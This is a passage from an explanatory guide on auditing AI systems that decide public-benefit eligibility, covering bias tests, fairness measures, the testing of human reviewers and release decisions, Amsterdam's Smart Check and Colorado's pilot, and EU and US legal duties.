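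| Wrong result for the income criterion | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

Here "abstentions" are referrals to a caseworker. The system wrongly denies twice as many eligible people who sent translated letters as eligible people whose letters were not translated. The results for each criterion suggest that the medical costs criterion is the main reason.

The auditor should count document requests even when the applicant eventually gets the grant, because each request adds a risk of losing it. Many people whom SNAP offices refuse over missed interviews or application mistakes are eligible, according to *Due Process on Hold* (2026).

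Group comparisons take a lot of cases. If *a* and *b* are the two error rates, this formula gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level:

```
n = 7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²
```

| Wrongful denial rates | Eligible applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,861 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,744 |

Only eligible people can be wrongly denied, so a test for wrongful denials has to sample extra files to find enough of them. If 60% of a group is eligible, finding 550 eligible people takes about 917 files. If the group makes up 5% of the caseload, a simple random sample would need more than 18,000 files to include that many from the group, so sampling the group separately is again more practical.

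Paired tests need far fewer cases than comparisons of separate groups because the two versions in each pair differ only in the signal. About 1,000 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.8-point gap in the two-name example. With separate groups and approval rates near 50%, the auditor would need roughly 12,000 applicants per group.

Small agencies may never have enough cases to compare groups reliably. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors of the same model pool their statistics, with protection against participants who send false figures. This could help states that use the same product if their rules are similar.

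Auditors who compare many groups and criteria will find some differences by chance. Among 36 comparisons with no real difference, about two will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Auditors should choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of tests.

### How reading errors affect some groups more than others

A system can treat every name alike and still make more mistakes about one group, because people's lives and documents differ. Four circumstances deserve their own tests:

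| Circumstance | Possible misreading | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular work | takes one good week as typical | pay the same monthly income in equal and unequal amounts |
| Shared household | counts a relative's wages as the applicant's | add a working cousin whose income doesn't count |
| Translated letter | loses a time period or confuses two benefits | compare the original with a human and a machine translation |
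| Unusual document | rejects valid proof or overlooks an amount | put the same wage on a pay stub and in an employer's letter |

A cleaner might earn $900 in the first week of a month and $300 in each of the other three, for a total of $1,800. If the system takes the first week's pay stub, multiplies it by 52 and divides by 12, it will record a monthly income of $3,900 and refuse her. It would record the correct income for an office worker who earns the same amount and has a single monthly pay stub. If one ethnic group does more irregular work, its wrongful denial rate will be higher even though the system never uses ethnicity.

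Models sometimes misread a document because of a name in it. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that process mortgage applications, added payments from people with different names to bank statements and asked seven models to identify the payments from abroad. The models labelled 15.7% of payments from people with English names as foreign, and far more of those from people with names in other languages. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in the Latin alphabet reduced the bias to about the level for Spanish and French names. Models from Chinese companies showed a similar bias against Chinese names.

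A benefits system with this fault might ask an applicant to explain a "foreign" payment that came from her brother across town. An audit of final decisions could miss the problem if she sent proof and got the grant.

Plain language can cause a similar problem when the system has to search for the relevant rule. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) reports that keyword-based search tools for benefits looked reliable on questions in agencies' wording but failed on the words applicants use. Adding related terms to the search partly fixed this. An auditor should therefore test the system with phrases from applicants' letters, such as "help with my heating" instead of the manual's "energy assistance".

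### What audits of names and writing style have found

Two early studies, both of models that are now old, gave conflicting results. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that simply telling a model not to discriminate greatly reduced bias in short invented scenarios. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but did not show this prejudice when the text stated the person's race.

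In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether names affect models' judgments in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attached 40 names to 12 base profiles in each field, with five names for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models scored each profile, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four candidates.

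None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 in their favour. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known biases in some rankings to check that their method could detect them. It reliably detected the larger biases but not the smallest, so the study can't rule out very small effects.

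Two problems in that audit could also affect others. When models were asked to say in their own words what the requests were for, they identified the obvious comparisons as fairness tests 89% of the time, and they always gave identical candidates the same rank. A benefits auditor should therefore spread paired letters among ordinary cases and never show the model both versions together. In another part of the study, a change in wording seemed to reverse the result by 0.32 points on the five-point scale. But the groups had received different applications, and the effect was 0.01 once the researchers corrected for this.

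Health audits have had mixed results. The pain-management study found no racial or sex difference that remained significant after statistical correction in four open models. But it used only six cases for that test, and for opioid decisions it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, with 32 versions of each. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that they found differences by race, housing, income and sexual or gender identity that had no medical justification. Many benefit rules depend on income and housing, so an eligibility audit would have to treat these two separately from the other traits.

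### Small average gaps and unstable decisions

Writing style may matter more than names when the system reads letters. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite 1,000 real complaints to financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education levels, social statuses and locations. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one.

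Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles got slightly better results, but no gap in the share awarded money exceeded half a percentage point. Individual decisions were much less stable. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the model. Most of these differences cancelled out in the group averages.

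An applicant refused benefits because of an unlucky phrase loses as much as one refused because of prejudice. The auditor should therefore report both the difference between groups and the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

Some of the rewrites had altered the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and the two models often flagged different rewrites. When Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged or that had different dollar amounts, GPT-4o-mini still gave different answers within 4.7% of pairs, compared with 5.0% before. Detected changes in the facts therefore did not cause most of the instability.

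Priest then had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87% on the three-level remedy scale, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not clearly make either system more consistent. For benefits, it is often better to extract the facts and have code decide from them, because style can then influence the decision only by affecting what is extracted.

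### Does changing a name test enough?

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) argue in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that swapping names misses the identity people reveal through their writing. They placed real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people before factual questions in five areas, including eligibility for US government benefits. The benefits questions contained all the relevant facts.

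The answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B varied with the earlier speaker's ethnicity, gender and age in every area. In some areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed detectably between Black and white users or between women and men. Qwen3 was much more sensitive to these traits than Llama 3 on questions about benefits.

That figure counts questions with a detectable difference, however small, so it doesn't mean that half of the decisions changed. The earlier conversations also covered different topics, so a model may have responded to the topic instead of the writer's identity. The method is more realistic than swapping names, but it makes the cause of a difference harder to establish.

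Name swaps are still worth running because they change only the name, so nothing else in the letter can justify a different decision. But a pass shows only that the system didn't respond to those names in those letters. An auditor also needs to test versions that differ in dialect, fluency and documents, and to measure error rates on real files. If the paired tests show no difference but one group is wrongly denied at twice the rate of another, the auditor should look at how the groups' files differ, starting with the criteria that the system gets wrong most often.

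### Bias that appears under realistic prompts

A simple prompt can also hide bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how models screen résumés that differ only in signals of race or gender. The models showed almost no bias when given a short prompt that warned against discrimination. Bias appeared when the researchers kept the warning and added realistic details, such as the employer's name and location and a description of its culture.

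Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates then rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women whenever a gender gap appeared. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Asking for reasons before the decision removed the gap between groups in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning.

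These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But Vohra and Ravikiran's reassuring results came from minimal prompts, so they do not show whether current models stay fair when given a long policy manual and a full case file. Paired tests also need to use the agency's exact set-up.

### Editing activations to reduce bias

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias in four open models by changing their activations:

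1. Run the model on invented cases that differ in race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by how much that activation normally varies. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction associated with race.
3. Find each group's average position along that direction, and take the midpoint.
4. Whenever the model processes new text, move its activations to the midpoint. Repeat all the steps for gender.

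```
new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction
```

If the two groups' average positions are 2 and 4, the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.5 moves back by 1.5, and one at 1.8 moves forward by 1.2. Both end up at 3, so the model can no longer distinguish them along that direction. It may still have the same information elsewhere in its activations.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below one point. Although the researchers derived the directions from invented cases, the edit also reduced bias when the only signal of race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop in Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

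The edit requires access to the model's weights. A benefits agency must not use it to remove information about age or disability that the rule requires. The agency should also repeat the extraction tests afterwards, because a small drop in the model's general ability could lead it to misread more letters. If the bias comes from mishandling irregular pay, editing a direction for race is unlikely to fix it.

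### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A correction can fail on live cases, as it did when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare system. The city's Smart Check, a scoring model rather than a language model, scored applications on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, to select which ones staff should investigate. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

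The first version of Amsterdam's algorithm wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city responded by *reweighting* the training data. Among applicants whom past investigators had considered worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for everyone else. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

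The city used the new version on live applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reported that the city ended the pilot in November 2023, after it had processed nearly 1,600 applications and cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

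Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and Smart Check wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from 0.9 percentage points against men to 5.3 points against women. The pilot's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. With so few cases, the city would have had trouble showing that even a fair system did not discriminate.

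Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the corrective reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked for this side effect. An auditor should list the groups to examine before anyone changes the model, and test all of them again afterwards.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's description in the Algorithm Register, still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot gives reason to doubt that. But the existing process was biased too, with caseworkers wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Critics such as the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart considered the whole project illegitimate, while one of its data scientists pointed out that ending it meant returning to biased caseworkers.

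### Which measure of fairness to use

Whether Smart Check's first version was unfair to people without Dutch citizenship depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four. A "false positive" here is someone wrongly flagged for investigation:

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | share of each group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | share of those flagged who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
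| False positive share | share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | share of those not needing investigation who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse according to the false discovery rate, but non-Dutch applicants worse according to the other three measures. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Supporters of the false discovery rate want the same proportion of flags to be wrong in every group.

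An imperfect system generally cannot satisfy all of these measures when the groups differ in the share of people who need investigating. In this data, investigators labeled about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others as needing investigation. Those labels depended on caseworkers' judgment, so the difference may reflect bias.

With a written rule and a sound answer key, much of the dispute goes away. Suppose a system makes each type of error equally often in two groups of 1,000 applicants:

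| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 600 | 300 |
| Wrongful denials | 30 (5% of the eligible) | 15 (5% of the eligible) |
| Wrongful approvals | 20 (5% of the ineligible) | 35 (5% of the ineligible) |
| Approval rate | 59% | 32% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 7.3% | 2.2% |

The last two rows differ even though eligible people in both groups have the same chance of a correct decision. If the system made no errors, every error measure would be zero for both groups, so the measures would no longer conflict. Approval rates would still be 60% and 30%, but that gap would come from the eligibility rule. The system could make the rates equal only by refusing eligible people or approving ineligible ones.

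The main measure should be the wrongful denial rate among eligible people, which is their chance of being denied something the law entitles them to. The auditor should report wrongful approvals and needless requests beside it. Equal rates alone are not enough, because a system that wrongly denies 20% of both groups is worse for everyone than one that wrongly denies 5% of one group and 8% of the other.

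These figures do not establish whether a system is lawful. Lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination, according to a Dutch research report (TUe, 2026). The answer key can also be biased, for example if the people who wrote it accept pay stubs but not employers' letters as proof of income when the law allows both.

### When there is no correct answer

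Some agencies cannot help everyone who qualifies, so they have to rank people. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether language models could rank homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability. They used answers to real intake questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the data private, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on their own computers.

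The models compared households two at a time, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The researchers repeated the process for each model and measured how similar its two rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Llama's two rankings scored between 0.13 and 0.25, depending on the type of household, and DeepSeek's between 0.03 and 0.48. The rankings' similarity to the official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

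The study did not measure gaps between demographic groups, and much stronger models have since replaced the two it tested. But it shows why an auditor should check repeatability before comparing groups. If a second run produces a very different list, the number of women or Black applicants near the top of a single list may be mostly luck.

The official scores can't be treated as correct answers either. Researchers have criticised them for bias, and the scores predicted caseworkers' decisions only moderately well for single adults and hardly at all for families. Without correct answers to compare against, the auditor can't count wrongful denials. Choosing between fairness measures is then a policy decision, which officials should make openly and before testing.

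Paired tests still work, because some details should not affect anyone's place in the queue. Unanswered questions were among the strongest influences on how several of the models ranked households. An auditor could replace one unimportant answer in a household's questionnaire with "no answer" and check whether the household's rank changes more than it does when the model ranks the unchanged questionnaire twice.

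## Auditing human review, deciding on release and testing again

Most agencies that use AI on case files say staff make the final decision. That protects applicants only if staff notice when the system is wrong. Suppose the heating-grant system wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 eligible applicants, while caseworkers who read the same files unaided wrongly refuse 40. If caseworkers judged the 50 refusals as well as they judge a fresh file, about two would remain (4% of 50). If they confirm most refusals after a glance, more than 40 could remain. The number also depends on how often the same confusing letter misleads both the system and the caseworkers. The auditor can't work it out from the separate error rates, and so has to test the system and the caseworkers together.

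### What staff do with wrong advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone and got 49% right on average. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question and got 70% right. Language models had generated the suggestions in advance and SNAP experts had checked them. The researchers chose which suggestions each caseworker saw, so they could set each chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

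The average hides what happened when the chatbot was wrong. These are the results for the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All | 38% | 19% | 73% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion did much more harm than a correct one did good. By these figures, a chatbot would have to be right more than four-fifths of the time to help on easy questions, but only about one time in six to help on hard ones. An assistant can therefore raise staff's overall score while making them worse at the cases they used to get right.

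The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They also rejected correct advice. Those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on hard questions.

Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the drop to 30% is a rough estimate. The caseworkers were nonprofit staff, who know less about SNAP than the eligibility workers who decide cases, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Someone who can read the applicant's letter while answering might do better.

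Staff add the most when they know something the system does not. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection with 4,681 observations. For randomly chosen families, the teams that decide which reports to investigate could consult an algorithm alongside their usual information. The study found gains in both efficiency and equity. A caseworker who sees only a model's summary of the letter has no information that the model lacks.

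### How to test the reviewers

The most direct way to test human review is to plant known errors. The auditor takes files whose correct results experts have confirmed, replaces the system's output with a wrong one and mixes the files into the normal queue. One file might wrongly show the heating-grant applicant's medical costs as $90 a month, with a plausible explanation of why her income is too high. Others should contain a missed exception, an outdated limit or a wrongful approval. The files should be invented or already closed, so that no planted decision reaches a real applicant. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not which files are planted.

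If caseworkers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 60 to 78%, or wider if a few caseworkers account for most of the misses. The share of wrong outputs should stay close to the system's real error rate, because people who find a mistake in every second file will start to look harder. At a 5% error rate, planting 100 errors takes a queue of about 2,000 files.

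To test whether caseworkers would do better without the system, which planted errors can't show, the auditor randomises whether they see the system's decision, only the extracted facts with the supporting passages, or no output. Comparing their decisions with the answer key shows whether the output helps and which form helps most. In a variant, caseworkers record their own decision before they see the system's. The auditor can then count how many correct decisions they changed to wrong ones after seeing the output, and how many wrong ones they corrected. But committing to a decision first may make people more careful, so the result applies only if the agency will also have caseworkers decide first.

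The case software should also log edits, reversals and the time spent on each file. If a letter takes three minutes to read and staff confirm refusals in 20 seconds, they are not reading the letters. In the humanities-grants case, such a log would have shown the lack of meaningful review long before a judge found it.

### Why appeals understate errors

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 100 eligible people in a month. Fifteen of them appeal, and 12 win. An agency that measures errors by counting successful appeals will record 12. It will miss the three people who lost their appeals and the 85 who didn't appeal, who may have missed the notice or the deadline, believed the stated reason, or given up. The count also omits wrongful approvals, which nobody appeals, and masked errors, which give applicants nothing to appeal.

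The count can also fall when the system gets worse. If the agency starts sending clearer but false explanations, fewer people will appeal and the system will seem to have improved. Groups that rarely appeal will also seem to get better decisions than groups that often do. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that lawsuits by a few plaintiffs cannot keep a benefits system lawful at the scale and speed of AI.

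### The Colorado unemployment pilot

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few randomised trials of a language model in a benefits office. The researchers, from Stanford's RegLab, worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department.

The tool drafts questions and does not decide claims. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, an adjudicator writes to one or both of them for more facts. This can take weeks, and many adjudicators kept their own banks of old questions to copy from. In the new tool, one model suggests topics, and the adjudicator chooses among them or types an instruction. A second model then drafts the questions, which the adjudicator edits. Both models were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, further trained on the state's past claims.

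The researchers used open models inside the department's secure cloud so that claimants' records never left it. Adjudicators drafted questions for real past claims, and the software recorded how long each draft took and what they changed.

**Measuring quality.** Because there is no answer key for a good set of questions, six of the department's quality reviewers compared two sets for the same claim, without knowing where either came from, and indicated on a five-point scale which would be better to send. They made 1,598 comparisons among drafts written with the tool, drafts written without it, the model's unedited drafts and the questions the department had originally sent. The researchers gave the reviewers no definition of quality, partly to keep the researchers' preferences out of the ratings. However, a preference alone doesn't explain what was wrong with the less preferred draft.

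In the trial, eight adjudicators worked on 200 claims in which the worker had quit. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The researchers could therefore compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, and different adjudicators' work on the same claim. They collected 788 drafts.

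In the results, *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds shorter with the tool | 0.8 |
| Questions per draft | 4.3 with the tool, 3.8 without | 0.002 |
| Quality, with and without the tool | no clear preference in 750 comparisons | 0.37 |
| Model's unedited draft against the original questions | reviewers preferred the model's in 54% of 90 comparisons and the original in 31% | 0.1 |
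| Trial adjudicators without the tool against the original questions | reviewers preferred the trial draft in 56% of 105 comparisons and the original in 26% | 0.001 |

The tool produced longer drafts but did not measurably improve speed or quality. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complex ones the time spent editing offset the time saved. With only eight adjudicators, the trial could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

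A less careful evaluation would have reached the opposite conclusion. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and the model's own draft questions seemed better than the department's old ones. Magesh and colleagues call that difference significant, although the *p*-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But adjudicators in the trial also wrote better questions than the old ones when they worked without the tool. They may have been unusually skilled, and they had no backlog to clear and knew that someone would judge their work. An agency that compares a new system with old files can easily credit the software with improvements that came from differences like these.

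Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two adjudicators wrote with it, and the gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. This suggests the tool could make adjudicators more consistent, but the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answers after the trial.

Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it completely. Their edits improved it, and the researchers found no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. Planting errors in the drafts would be a stronger test, because nobody knows how many unchanged drafts contained a fault the adjudicator should have caught. The trial also did not measure whether better questions led to more accurate decisions or fewer appeals.

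### Deciding whether to release the system

The agency should set separate limits on the rates of wrongful denials and wrongful approvals before anyone sees the results. Each route and each group needs its own limits, since a good average can hide a failure that affects few people. The limits should apply to the top of the confidence interval, so that a small test is unlikely to pass by luck.

The agency then has four main options:

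- Full use, in which the system decides every case.
- Approvals only, in which the system approves people and sends every proposed denial to a caseworker.
- Drafting only, in which the system extracts the facts and a caseworker makes every decision.
- No use, which leaves the present process in place.

In this invented audit of the heating grant, the agency tests all four on the same files. Each cell gives the number of errors, followed by the upper limit of the 95% interval for the error rate.

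| Error and sample | Limit | Present process | Full use | Approvals only | Drafting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials, 1,000 eligible people | 3% | 40 (5.4%) | 50 (6.5%) | 15 (2.5%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Wrongful approvals, 1,000 ineligible people | 5% | 30 (4.3%) | 20 (3.1%) | 30 (4.3%) | 22 (3.3%) |
| Wrongful denials, 300 eligible people who need the medical-costs exception | 8% | 14 (7.7%) | 60 (24.9%) | 27 (12.8%) | 21 (10.5%) |
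| Wrongful denials, 500 eligible people with translated letters | 5% | 25 (7.3%) | 40 (10.7%) | 12 (4.1%) | 14 (4.6%) |

The last two limits are looser because smaller samples give wider intervals. For brevity, the table leaves out the age and disability routes, which would need their own rows.

Full use of the system fails three of the four limits. When only the system's approvals take effect without review, caseworkers correct 35 of its 50 wrongful denials. But they also approve ten ineligible people whom the system had rightly refused, and the system's 20 wrongful approvals remain.

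The present process fails to meet two limits, so rejecting the system would not be safe either. If 60,000 of 100,000 applicants are eligible, caseworkers alone would wrongly deny about 2,400 of them, and the approvals-only arrangement would wrongly deny about 900.

No option passes every test, because of the medical-costs exception. Caseworkers handle it better when they do not see the system's output. With drafting only, they make seven more mistakes on those 300 files than they do unaided, presumably because they accept the system's misreadings.

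The best decision here is to have caseworkers decide alone when an applicant's income is between $1,800 and $2,200, and to use the approvals-only arrangement for everyone else. The agency should sort applicants by the income on the application form, not the income the system extracted. It should also test the combined arrangement before release, then start with one office or a small share of cases.

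Testing the current process matters as much as testing the system. Published error rates are a poor substitute for that test. For example, Magesh and colleagues cite a figure of 44% for incorrect SNAP denials, but it comes from USDA's case and procedural error rate, which also counts procedural faults.

### Testing again after release

An audit describes one version of a system, so the agency should record the prompt, rules, model version, settings, tools and scanning software behind every decision. Settings include the amount of reasoning and the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. A model name alone isn't enough, because a model's answers can change without announcement, as Claude Opus 4.6's did on the Aethis tests.

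A *regression set* is a fixed collection of test cases that the agency reruns to detect changes. For the heating grant, it could contain several letters for each of the 13 cases in the coverage table, plus one for every error that staff or applicants have found since. The agency should run it every week and after each update, and compare the results case by case, because the total number of errors would stay the same if five were fixed and five new ones appeared.

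If developers see the regression set often enough, they will tune the system to it, even without meaning to. The auditor should write fresh letters for each round and keep them private until the test is over. Suppose the system gets 196 of 200 cases right in the regression set but only 182 of 200 fresh ones of the same kind. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, and the lower score is the better guide to how the system treats new applicants.

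Some changes call for only part of the audit:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of it | the whole audit |
| New prompt, settings or tools | the full set of test cases, paired tests and planted errors |
| New income limit or exception | the answer key, threshold cases and notices |
| New application form or scanning software | extraction, including photos and translated letters |
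| New screen or instructions for caseworkers | planted errors and the randomised comparison |
| Sudden shift in approvals, abstentions or reversals | a random sample of recent decisions, then whatever it points to |

The agency should also check a random sample of live decisions every month, because applicants and their documents change even when the software stays the same.

### Repairing past decisions

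When a test reveals an error, fixing the software helps only future applicants. Suppose the agency learns that an update on March 3 made the system treat some weekly costs as monthly, and the agency has refused 4,000 people since then. It can run the corrected system on all 4,000 files and give caseworkers every case whose result changes. If 220 results change and caseworkers confirm that 180 of those people were eligible, the agency should pay them what they missed without waiting for them to appeal.

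The corrected system may still overlook some people, so experts should also check a random sample of the 3,780 unchanged refusals. If they find no errors in 300, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or up to 38 more people wrongly refused. Searching the records for the words "a week" would be quicker than running every file again, but would miss anyone who wrote "weekly" or "every Friday".

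Wrongful approvals need a separate policy. The applicant did nothing wrong and may have spent the money, so before the agency demands repayment, it should find out whether the law allows a waiver.

### What the audit report must contain

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls for checks that people can carry out, document and compare, each tied to a specific legal requirement. For an eligibility system, an outsider needs the following to repeat the work:

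- the legal texts, the answer key's code and the record of disputed interpretations
- the sampling method, dates and exclusions, and how experts settled disagreements
- the test cases or, where some must stay private, examples of them and the method that generated the rest
- the full system configuration, every raw response and the scoring code
- counts of each type of error for each criterion, route and group, with confidence intervals
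- the number of caseworkers, how the agency chose them, what they saw and how long they had
- the limits, the date the agency set them and any later changes
- failed runs, corrected mistakes and the auditor's financial ties to the vendor

For private test cases, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that contains them. If the auditor later shows the cases to a court or another auditor, a matching hash confirms that nobody has altered them since the hash was published.

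### Legal duties in the European Union

Annex III of the EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, will use it to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The main duties do not apply yet. A regulation the European Union adopted on July 8, 2026 postponed them for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. An agency that replaces its model could have to comply sooner. EU data protection law already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person.

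Several of the coming duties under the EU AI Act match steps of an audit. Developers must test a high-risk system before its release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", as quoted in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74* calls for consistent performance throughout a system's life, which a regression set can help to demonstrate. Article 14 of the act requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so reviewers' responses to planted errors are relevant evidence. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the system, as a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but an agency should keep them longer because six months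 is too short for repairing old decisions.

The July regulation also helps with group comparisons by allowing developers and agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. They can do this if other data would not be enough and if they limit access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

A drafting tool may be exempt from the high-risk rules. The text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* exempts systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" and do not materially influence decisions. The European Commission gives examples of systems outside the benefits category, such as one that only indicates which office should assess an application. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and the SNAP trial in Los Angeles shows that suggestions can strongly influence staff. Before claiming the exemption, an agency should have evidence that its tool doesn't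 materially influence decisions.

Most detailed technical standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

### Legal duties in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo M-25-21 classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system that decides eligibility for a federal benefit fits that description. The memo requires federal agencies to test such systems before use, assess their impact, keep monitoring them, train staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. It does not directly cover the state offices that run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

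Federal rules require state offices to reserve benefits determinations for merit staff, who are civil servants hired through a competitive process. Ho and colleagues find that these rules conflict with others on outsourcing technology and leave it unclear how much a state may automate. A state should ask the federal agency responsible for the programme before letting the system approve people without a caseworker.

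State AI laws vary. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023) requires state agencies to complete an impact assessment before using an AI system, to ensure that it will not cause unlawful discrimination. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed its effective date in 2025. An agency's lawyers should check which version of the law will be in force on the planned release date.

Constitutional due process applies in every state. Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI for benefits without evaluating it probably violates due process, because the test in Mathews v. Eldridge depends partly on the risk of a wrong decision. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling. If courts accept it, an agency could lose a case because it never measured that risk, even if its system makes few mistakes.
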